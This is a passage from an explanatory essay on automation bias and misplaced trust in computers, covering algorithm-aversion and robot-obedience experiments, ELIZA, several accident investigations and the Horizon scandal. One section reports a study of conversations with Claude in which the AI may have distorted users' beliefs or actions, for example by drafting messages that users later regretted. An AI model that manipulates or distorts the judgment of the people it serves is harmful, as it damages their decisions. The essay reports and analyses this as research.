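People's confidence in their own judgment explains part of the disagreement. Using the airline passenger task from Dietvorst and colleagues, Logg and colleagues asked 403 people whose prediction should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant, 88 percent chose the algorithm, compared with 66 percent when the alternative was themselves. When Dietvorst and colleagues made the target for a bonus easier to hit, participants became more confident in their own predictions and less likely to choose the model, although their confidence in the model did not change. An experiment that asks people to choose between a computer and themselves can therefore make them look averse to computers when they are mainly attached to their own opinions.

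Professionals may discount all advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 members of the public. The public gave the algorithm more weight than human advisers, but the professionals gave little weight to either. Discounting the algorithm's advice made the professionals' forecasts less accurate than the public's, though the comparison covers only three forecasts. In one of them, ignoring the advice would have helped, because the advised probability was 12 percent and the event happened.

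In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight. They treated the AI system's prediction and their own information as independent, which can mean counting the same evidence twice. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance. The experiment did not compare advice labelled as an AI's with advice labelled as a person's, so it does not show whether the radiologists would have trusted a colleague more. The Greek teachers were also professionals, and they deferred to the algorithm on harsh marks, so expertise does not reliably make people sceptical of computers.

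The type of task also matters. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on friends rather than recommendation software when choosing books, films and jokes. A friend may know your taste better than a program. People gave the algorithm more weight when predicting next week's music chart, which may be because that task, though it also concerns taste, has a right answer that past data can help to find.

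People may also follow advice mainly when it fits what they already believe, whatever its source. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, call this selective adherence. In experiments in the Netherlands, they found no general tendency to follow an algorithm more than a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Civil servants in a later experiment did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory government algorithm had made them more careful.

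### Over-reliance without a preference

These experiments do not show a general preference for computers. *In Praise of Computation* found that people split about equally when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings, and that many moved towards the algorithm once they learned something about it. In Skitka's scenarios, participants likewise did not, on average, prefer a computer to gauges.

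People can rely too much on a computer's advice without preferring it to a person's. Suppose 100 doctors examine an X-ray of a healthy bone, and without advice, ten of them wrongly see a fracture. If they are wrongly told there is one, 30 make the error, whether the advice comes from a colleague or a computer. A label experiment would find no difference between the two sources, even though the computer's advice tripled the number of errors.

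In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested messages about public policies on 1,601 people. Participants found the messages equally persuasive whether the label named an AI system or a human expert. Most believed the labels, and the messages shifted participants' views by almost 10 percentage points on average, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*.

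Even people who usually give advice too little weight can rely on it too much when it is wrong. Suppose someone guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds when he weighs 160, and always moves 40 percent of the way towards any advice. If the advice is 160, they move only to 154, so they rely on it too little. If the advice is 110, they move to 134 and their error grows from 10 pounds to 26, so they rely on it too much. Both mistakes can happen even if they give a computer's advice the same weight as a person's.

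Label experiments also leave out an important part of automation bias, because they need an explicit piece of advice to label. Kahn and colleagues note that their experiment could not measure omission errors. A pilot who assumes that an engine is healthy because no warning has appeared may have no view on whether computers give better advice than people, and may rely on the alerting system because nothing else is monitoring the engine.

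## Do people treat computers as magical, or as authorities to obey?

Experiments with source labels measure how much weight people give to one piece of advice, but they reveal less about how people regard a machine they work with every day and don't understand. Sheridan took up that question in a 1980 magazine article, "Computer Control and Human Alienation", arguing that automation was alienating the people who used it.

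### Alienation and the golem

In a later essay, Sheridan listed six forms that alienation could take among people who supervise robots:

1. The operator no longer has physical contact with the product.
2. The operator does different work from before, and may lose skills and a sense of identity.
3. The operator cannot tell what the machine will do next, and becomes mystified and anxious.
4. The operator comes to depend on the machine and so feels inferior to it.
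5. The operator begins to feel like the machine's slave.
6. The operator gives up responsibility for what the machine does.

Sheridan's essay *Automation* gives a longer list, which also includes intimidation by the computer's power and has "user mystification and misplaced trust" as a single item.

Sheridan presented these as possibilities and reported no measurements. An anxious operator may check a machine more often, while one who feels inferior to it may see no point in checking. Looking back in 2014, Sheridan described users who don't quite trust automation but sometimes expect it to know more than it does. He thought these expectations were especially likely to cause trouble in unusual situations.

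Sheridan compared the computer to the golem, a clay figure in Jewish legend that comes to life and serves its maker. The comparison comes from *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. A golem carries out its orders literally, and a computer likewise does what its program specifies, which may not be what the user wants. In 2013, for example, the pilot of an airliner approaching San Francisco chose an autopilot mode to descend faster, but the aircraft started to climb because it was below the altitude selected in the autopilot.

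A pilot can be wrong about an autopilot without overestimating its power. The autopilot can fly the aircraft, but it has no access to the pilot's intention.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who also worked at MIT, had seen people credit a much simpler program with understanding. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist who turns a patient's statements back into questions. The program looked for keywords and rearranged the user's words, so it could respond to a remark about someone's mother by asking to hear more about the family, without having any information about what a mother or a family is.

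In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with the program. Other people objected when he proposed to record their conversations with it, because they felt he would be spying on their private thoughts. Some psychiatrists believed that a more developed version could treat patients.

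These are anecdotes, and a person may want privacy with a program, as with a diary, without believing that it understands them. Nobody in these stories obeyed ELIZA or believed it over better evidence. But the secretary confided in it even though she knew it was a program. Even technical knowledge may not prevent this. In *Computer as Rorschach*, Turkle (1980) described how people's ideas about computers carry personal and political feelings, and found this more developed among computer experts than among the general public.

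Weizenbaum mainly argued that people should not give computers the authority to make certain decisions, such as those of a judge or a therapist, however good the programs became. These decisions require an understanding that comes from living a human life, which a computer cannot do. He also warned about large programs that many programmers had patched over many years until nobody understood the whole. The people who depend on such a program cannot check or explain its results, so nobody takes responsibility for them. His examples included the Vietnam War, in which officers chose where to bomb using output from computers they did not understand.

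An organisation can make a computer authoritative by treating its output as settled, even if no one involved is in awe of it. Courts do this when they presume that a computer was working properly.

### From consultant to authority

A machine may also seem to have a will of its own because of how it displays information. Nadine Sarter and David Woods called this impression perceived animacy in a 1994 paper on cockpit automation. *Social Implications*, MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on supervisory control, summarises their explanation. When a system can do a great deal by itself but gives its operator little feedback, the operator may come to see it as an independent agent that acts deliberately.

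Suppose a flight computer switches modes when the aircraft reaches a certain height, and the only sign is a few changed letters on a display. A pilot who misses the letters sees the aircraft level off for no apparent reason. Even a pilot who knows the program's rules well could be mystified, because they don't know the mode has switched.

The slides raise a different concern about APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), which hospitals use to estimate how likely intensive care patients are to die. Doctors might take the estimate into account when they consider withdrawing life support. The concern is that a tool for consultation could become an authority, with staff following its recommendation by default and giving it little thought.

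Suppose APACHE correctly gives each of 100 patients a 90 percent chance of dying. Ten of them would survive with treatment, but the estimate cannot show which ten. A doctor who treats the estimate as one opinion can combine it with what they know about the patient. If the hospital instead withdraws life support from everyone at 90 percent, all 100 may die. The records would then suggest that APACHE had underestimated the risk, and nobody would discover that ten of the patients could have survived. The slides give no evidence that any hospital used APACHE in this way, so this is only a hypothetical example of how a computer could gain authority.

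### Four reasons for going along with a computer

Someone who follows a computer may be in awe of it, but there are at least three other possible reasons. An observer who sees only the decision cannot tell them apart, although they should respond to different things:

| Reason | What the person might think | What should change their behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Awe** | "I can't imagine how it does this." | Learning how it works |
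| **Obedience** | "I don't want to do this, but it told me to." | Learning that they are free to refuse |
| **Deference to expertise** | "It knows more about this than I do." | Seeing it make mistakes on the same subject |
| **Convenience** | "It's probably good enough, and checking takes time." | Easier checking or higher stakes |

Deferring to a computer as an expert is reasonable when it is better at the task. It becomes mystification when the person credits the computer with knowledge it lacks. People can also defer to a computer out of convenience, without believing anything false about it. An office worker who stops checking payments because the software rarely gets one wrong may understand the software well.

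### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot that had just performed badly. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led each volunteer to a meeting room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice.

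While the volunteer sat in the room with the door closed, the experimenters filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building rather than to the marked doorway the volunteer had come in through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. Another 16 took part in smaller tests of other failures. In some, an experimenter told the volunteers that the robot had broken down. In others, the robot directed them during the emergency to a dark room with furniture in the way. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit, which means that 11 of the 16 in the smaller tests followed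 it.

Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, thought people seemed to believe robots know more about the world than they really do. That would be mystification, but following the robot may also have been reasonable. The hallway the volunteers had come in by was smoky, and in the main experiment the robot pointed to another exit. They could also reasonably assume that whoever provided an emergency robot had given it information about fires. Every volunteer had a robot, so the experiment does not show how many people would have avoided the smoky hallway without one.

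The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several other explanations that the researchers considered. The volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought that following it was part of the experiment. Many were students, who may trust technology more than other people do.

The robot's earlier mistakes may also have reduced the volunteers' trust somewhat without the experiment detecting it. About 13 people saw the mistakes, and all of them followed the robot. But even if only 75 percent of people would follow such a robot, everyone in a group of 13 would sometimes follow it. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, people in earlier computer simulations, which had no realistic emergency, did stop trusting a robot after it made mistakes.

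The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency. Deference to expertise is at least as good an explanation, since people who need a way out have reason to follow a guide that seems to know one. Obvious mistakes during the emergency itself made some people question the robot, which suggests they were still judging whether it knew the way.

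### Obeying a robot

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Placing robots in positions of authority*, chose a task in which expertise hardly mattered. Participants changed file extensions from .jpg to .png, supposedly to provide data for a machine learning system. The experimenters told them three times that they could stop whenever they liked.

When participants tried to stop, an experimenter urged them to go on, first with "Please continue" and finally by saying that the experiment required it. The session ended if they still insisted on stopping, or after 80 minutes. The experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat for half of the participants and a 58-centimetre-tall robot with a childlike voice, controlled by a hidden operator, for the rest. The design followed Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter pressed people to give what they believed were electric shocks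 to someone else.

Two of the researchers reported the results in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). When the actor was in charge, 86 percent of participants carried on for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46 percent when the robot was. People argued with the robot and proposed compromises, and some said afterwards that they had continued despite thinking it might be broken.

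This is the clearest evidence of obedience, because the participants were doing something they did not want to do and knew they could refuse. Awe is an unlikely explanation, since they argued with the robot and suspected it was faulty. The experiment also does not support the idea that machines have special authority, because participants obeyed the person far more.

Participants may have obeyed the robot partly because of the authority of the people behind it. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* includes a passage from the study noting that participants may shift the authority role from the robot to a person. They had agreed to help human researchers, who had put the robot in charge. The study compared the robot only with the actor, so it doesn't show whether a printed notice with the same four messages would have worked as well.

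In a follow-up by Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), *Please continue, we need more data*, about half of the participants again kept working for a robot after saying that they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect on obedience of the robot's body type, or of whether it seemed autonomous or remote-controlled. If people obey a remote-controlled robot as readily as an autonomous one, they don't need to believe that it has a mind to obey it. Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that the robot's perceived authority may matter more.

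But presenting a robot as an authority can make it less persuasive. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes an experiment with a robot called Pepper. When the researchers presented it as a peer, it persuaded both men and women about 60 percent of the time. When they presented it as an authority, the figure fell to about 45 percent for women and 25 percent for men.

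None of these obedience experiments measured automation bias. The people renaming files had no computer advice to compare with other information, and they understood what they were doing. Obedience would matter more where an employer expects staff to follow a computer, because a worker might notice the computer's mistake and still do what it says.

### AI that seems magical

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested awe more directly in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They measured people's knowledge of AI with multiple-choice tests and compared it with their willingness to use AI. In most of the seven studies, people who knew less were more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite, and all 36 insurance executives the researchers surveyed said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

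One study surveyed 1,006 people chosen to represent the US population. They answered 25 questions about AI, rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical", and said whether they would prefer a person or an AI system to do five tasks, including inventing a recipe and coming up with a funny story. On average, people who got ten more questions right favoured the person by about one more point on a seven-point scale and rated AI about 0.9 points less magical.

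Tully and colleagues argue that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it because it seems magical to them. In one study, this sense of magic statistically accounted for only about 10 to 30 percent of the link. In another, with 1,000 participants, people who knew less about AI also reported more awe, such as getting goosebumps when they thought about it. But they rated AI as less capable than more knowledgeable participants did, and feared its effects on humanity more.

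In these ratings, the people most inclined to find AI magical tended to rate its capabilities lower, which suggests that awe is different from mystification. They may have been impressed by what AI did without expecting it to be right about anything else. Sheridan's anxious, mystified operator is more like them than like someone who believes the computer is infallible.

In the last study, 1,006 people considered either tasks that seemed to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, or tasks from the same fields that did not, such as checking a news outlet's sources. People who knew less about AI were more willing to use it for the tasks that seemed to need human qualities, but less willing to use it for the others. Knowledge therefore seems to change which tasks people would give to AI, as well as how many.

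Careless answers could produce part of this pattern. People who click without reading will do badly on a test and tend to answer near the middle of a rating scale. If attentive people prefer a human for opinion pieces and AI for checking sources, careless participants will seem to like AI more for the first task and less for the second. The researchers screened for inattention in most of the studies. In one study of 234 students, the link remained whether or not they excluded students who failed the attention check, so carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation.

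Students in that study rated how likely they were to use AI for four writing assignments, and those who knew less about AI said they were more likely to use it. Some of them may have wanted AI for convenience rather than out of awe, because they found writing harder and had more to gain from help. A separate study of 401 people found that the link between AI knowledge and past use of AI remained after adjusting for general knowledge, but it did not measure writing ability.

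Another of the seven studies compared 27 countries and found more favourable attitudes to AI in countries with less "AI talent". That measure counts things such as AI job titles and programming activity, so it may reflect the size of a country's AI industry more than what the average person knows. None of the seven studies tried to teach people about AI, so the results cannot show that education would make people less willing to use it. The studies also did not measure whether anyone followed a wrong answer.

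### Authority in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of submission in people's conversations with Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team had Claude models analyse 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, and did not read the conversations themselves.

They also measured authority projection, in which a user treats the AI system as an authority whose guidance is superior or final. They rated it on four levels, from none to severe. Telling the system that it is the expert on a subject is mild. Regularly putting its judgment above one's own, for example by telling it "you know better than me", is moderate. Explicitly submitting to the system, or treating it as a ruler or a god, is severe.

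The Decoder, a news site, reports that severe authority projection appeared in about one in 3,900 of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, or roughly 400. Some users called Claude "Master" and themselves its servant, asked permission for everyday decisions, and deferred to it about money and relationships.

Even this small number probably includes people who were not submitting to anything. Some of the conversations were role-play, and some contained phrases such as "Problem solved, my master" in computer code. When the researchers sorted 539 conversations by the role Claude played, the second most common group had the user as master and Claude as servant, and the software had flagged those conversations by mistake.

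The most common role users gave Claude was expert, mentor or adviser. They asked it for direction on careers, relationships and other personal decisions, which looks like deference to expertise. Treating Claude as an owner or master was also fairly common. A smaller group treated it as a spiritual or divine figure, which is the closest of these roles to awe. Sharma and colleagues stress that deference is not harmful in itself, since people also reasonably treat doctors as authorities.

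People may hand decisions to Claude more often for convenience than because they see it as an authority. The researchers also analysed 13,172 conversations in which users left personal decisions or actions to Claude to at least a moderate degree. Many users asked it to write a message to a partner or relative and accepted the text with a word such as "perfect". They could do that without believing that Claude has authority over them, or even that it writes better than they do.

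Signs of harm were more common when users projected more authority onto Claude. The researchers took conversations in which Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs, judgments or actions, and looked for evidence that it had. One sign was a user who sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". However, the same AI model rated both the authority and the harm from the same conversation, so one emotional exchange could have raised both ratings. People in distress may also be more likely both to look for an authority and to regret what they do.

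The researchers could not follow users from one conversation to the next. A user may call Claude "Master" and ignore its advice, or follow all of it without ever mentioning authority. The study also did not compare Claude's advice with other information users had, so it cannot show how often users who deferred to Claude followed advice they could have known was wrong.

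## What part has misplaced trust played in accidents and injustices?

After a serious accident, investigators can often find out what information people had besides the computer's output, because they recover recordings, test the equipment and question those involved.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. About an hour later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and compass heading. This method ignores wind and current, which were slowly pushing the ship west. The autopilot treated the estimates as satellite positions. The next night the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The accident injured nobody but cost about $7 million.

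The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reports that a map on the radar screen showed the ship on its planned track. When the GPS receiver lost the satellites, it chirped for one second and then displayed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters. The receiver was in a chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. The officers knew what the letters meant and read the ship's coordinates from the same small screen every hour, yet all of them testified that they had not seen the letters.

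Two safeguards failed because they used the same data as the autopilot. The master required officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they plotted the GPS coordinates, so the chart always matched the screen. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's dead reckoning. But once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and heading, the two positions were nearly identical and the alarm stayed silent.

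The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from radio signals sent from land. It showed the correct position after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 5 pm and 6 pm and found that their positions differed by about a mile. If the ship drifted steadily, the difference should have been about 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

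Near the coast, the officers could also check the ship's position by eye. The chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it directly, but the displays showed the ship on course, so he assumed it was the entrance buoy. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck.

The second officer, who took over at 8 pm, never saw the next buoy. He told the master he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the lanes do not normally see, and later blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing.

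The NTSB listed the officers' over-reliance on the automated system first among the probable causes. It also blamed the company's training, the system's design and the second officer's failure to act. This is about as clear a case of automation bias as one could find in a real accident, because the weather was good, the officers had hours to check, and the second receiver was in the room where they plotted the ship's position.

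### Asiana 214

The Royal Majesty's GPS had lost its signal, but the automation worked as designed when Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed on 6 July 2013. The Boeing 777 was too high as it approached San Francisco, and the pilot flying it chose an autopilot mode to descend faster. The plane began to climb instead, and he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally controls the plane's speed, into a "hold" mode that leaves the thrust where the pilot set it.

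The pilot believed the autothrottle would still keep the aircraft at its approach speed of 137 knots. The speed fell to 103 knots, and the aircraft hit a seawall just short of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died.

According to Lacagnina's *Mismanaged Descent* (2014), the crew could have seen the airspeed and the change to "hold" on their instruments, and the lights beside the runway that turned red when the aircraft was too low. Three pilots were in the cockpit on a clear day. A pilot pushed the throttles forward 28 seconds after the speed dropped below 137 knots, according to Cox's *Automation exceptions and flight path management*. A low-speed warning did sound, but its designers had intended it for cruising flight rather than landing, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

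Cox, who worked on the NTSB's investigation, found that many other 777 pilots did not know about this exception either. Boeing's manual was unclear about it, and the airline's training slides left it out. One instructor had run into the problem and taught his students about it, including the accident pilot, but his warning was never added to the manuals. The airline also told pilots to use as much automation as possible. The NTSB thought the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed if he had had more practice flying the 777 by hand. Sheridan suggests the design was also at fault, because busy pilots may be unable to keep track of so many modes.

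The pilot thought the autothrottle could do something it couldn't do in that mode, which is a limited form of mystification. It is hard to say how much this belief contributed to the crash. The NTSB lists reliance on automation as one of four reasons the crew monitored the speed poorly, along with their expectations, a heavy workload and fatigue. A tired, busy crew might also have missed the falling speed in an aircraft with no autothrottle.

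### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The Patriot system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile.

The operators had few ways to check this. Military aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio signal to identify them as friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that this equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries also had weak links to other radars, so operators could not easily compare readings. An operator who thinks a missile is approaching has very little time to look for other evidence.

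CSET nevertheless treats the shootdowns as a case of automation bias. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said training relied more on drills than on judgment. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the launch. That person went along with the computer's mistake, but this was automation bias only if other available information contradicted the computer.

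The Defense Science Board criticized how the Army had set up the Patriot system. Crews had learned to trust the software in a way that would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The board recommended giving operators more control.

The same trust helped the crews against real missiles. According to the board, the batteries stopped at least eight of the nine and probably the ninth. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco say in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005) that the system did this in fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. They argue that missiles now approach too fast for people to manage without such help.

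The Patriot's error rate depends heavily on what one compares its mistakes with. The Army Research Laboratory reports that 18 percent of the Patriot's engagements were friendly fire, which matches two aircraft out of 11 targets. The two shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 friendly flights. The Defense Science Board points out that about 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could cause a shootdown.

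Giving people more control does not prevent every such mistake. The Navy had trained its crews to rely on their own judgment more than the Army had, but in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to CSET, the ship's Aegis system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

### The Uber test car

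On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. It never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. The car hit and killed her at 39 miles per hour.

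The operator could have seen the pedestrian by watching the road. A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down towards her phone and looking up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona. It called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber's operators clearly needed to watch the road because the company was testing an unfinished system that it expected to fail, though it is often hard to say how much monitoring a system warrants.

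Uber had made the car more dependent on its operator. It had switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, and Uber's replacement system would not brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable. It had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency or supervised its operators effectively. The pedestrian's actions and weak state oversight also contributed to the crash.

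Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The NTSB looks for changes that could prevent another accident rather than assigning legal blame, and Uber had the power to make most of those changes.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Many branches were run by sub-postmasters, self-employed people whom the Post Office held responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often demanded that the sub-postmaster repay it. It prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

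CSET puts the number of wrongful prosecutions in the Horizon scandal at 736 and describes the scandal as a notable case of automation bias, in which users accepted the system's errors despite substantial contrary evidence. But many people who used Horizon every day disputed its figures, and it was mainly the Post Office and the courts that believed the software.

Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, repeatedly called the helpline about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. Castleton had no lawyer. In 2007, a High Court judge held that he had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong, and found that the Horizon accounting system was working properly. Castleton also had to pay £321,000 in legal costs.

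Accused sub-postmasters were largely unable to get the evidence that could have helped them. Fujitsu kept records of known errors in Horizon, and its staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In 2019, after a group of sub-postmasters sued, the High Court found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew. In 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more convictions.

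A legal presumption made computer evidence harder to challenge. Until 2000, anyone using a computer record as evidence in a criminal case in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this rule impractical, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

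The prosecution had to prove guilt, but it did not have to prove that Horizon was reliable unless the defendant first produced some evidence of a fault. A sub-postmaster could say that the money had never been missing, but usually could not explain which part of the software had gone wrong.

A system that is nearly always right can still be wrong about most of the shortfalls it shows, because shortfalls are rare. Suppose that 10,000 people each run a branch, and ten of them steal in a given year. The software detects all ten thefts but also wrongly shows a shortfall in 50 honest branches. It is right about 99.5 percent of the branches, yet 50 of its 60 shortfalls are false. A court that presumes each shortfall is real would be wrong five times out of six.

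Each court saw only one case, but the Post Office could see all of them and had the power to investigate. When hundreds of people with good records appeared to be stealing, it had reason to suspect the Horizon software. It also had strong reasons not to, because its accounts, earlier convictions and reputation all depended on Horizon. One researcher quoted by CSET calls the scandal a "gross failure of management" rather than of technology.

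The Ministry of Justice called for evidence in January 2025 on the presumption that computers work correctly. Reform is difficult partly because criminal courts rely on many kinds of machines, from breathalysers to large accounting systems, and fully proving their reliability in every case would be slow and expensive. Requiring more proof only for complex software would avoid much of that delay and expense. But a new rule would not have been enough in the Horizon cases if the Post Office had still withheld evidence of faults, or if courts had accepted a general assurance from Fujitsu that the system worked.

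### The school in Minab

Much less is known about the strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

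Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision.

These accounts do not necessarily conflict. Software can work as designed while people rely on it too much, as in the Asiana crash. Outdated intelligence could also have misled a careful person who had no AI system. If officers checked a target against the same old records the system used, they would have found agreement, as the Royal Majesty's officers did when they plotted GPS positions on a chart. To establish automation bias, an investigation would have to show what the system recommended, who approved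 it, and whether that person had newer information and enough time to use it.

### What accident reports leave out

Even thorough accident reports cannot show how often misplaced trust leads to harm, or whether people would have done better by trusting their computers less, because investigations begin after something has gone wrong. According to the NTSB, for example, the Royal Majesty's GPS had proved reliable over three and a half years, but nobody counted the watches on which officers trusted it without checking and came to no harm.

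Investigators also know the outcome of the accident they are studying. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an event's outcome tend to judge that outcome more predictable than people who don't. To someone who knows that the Royal Majesty ran aground, each unexpected light is obviously a warning, but the second officer saw the lights one at a time while his main display showed nothing wrong.

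Comparing a crew with other crews can reduce this problem. At 500 feet above the airport, Asiana 214 was descending too fast with its engines idling, and the airline's rules required the crew to abandon the landing. Lacagnina quotes the NTSB's figure that crews continue about 97 percent of such unstable approaches. Continuing was dangerous but normal, so it is weak evidence that this crew was unusually careless or unusually trusting of automation.

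Most accidents also have several causes, and removing any one of them might have prevented the accident. A secure antenna cable, a louder alarm, the right depth setting or one look at the Loran-C receiver could have kept the Royal Majesty from running aground. It therefore makes little sense to say that automation bias caused a quarter of the grounding and the cable another quarter.

These reports also don't always provide independent support for the psychological research. The NTSB established separately that the Royal Majesty's officers had not checked their position before the ship grounded, but it explained this partly by citing laboratory research, namely the 1993 flight experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues and work by Mosier and Skitka.

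One way to separate a person's bias from their circumstances is to ask whether others in the same position would have done the same. All three of the Royal Majesty's watch officers missed the letters on the GPS display, which suggests a problem with the display, the training or the routine. But only the second officer told the master he had seen a buoy when he had not. Many 777 pilots misunderstood the autothrottle, so replacing one pilot would not have removed the risk. In the Patriot shootdowns, even a sceptical operator might have made the same mistake because of poor identification equipment and lack of time.

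The same question applies to the operator in Tempe, whose conduct was unusual if Uber's other operators rarely looked at their phones. If many of them did, the company had given people a job that they were unlikely to do well. Uber could have found out before anyone died by regularly checking video from driver-facing cameras like the one in her car.

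## Do people catch the errors of current AI systems?

Experiments can show how often people catch a machine's mistakes, while accident investigators mostly see the ones that nobody caught in time. In the 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists the most, but moderately experienced ones did little better. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, their accuracy fell from 81 percent to 25 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

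The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so the results do not show how many they would have misjudged without one. Several later experiments also tested people without suggestions.

### Doctors with a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult their usual references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model released in 2024. For half of the doctors, the experimenters deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

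Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases and the second group's in 76.1 percent.

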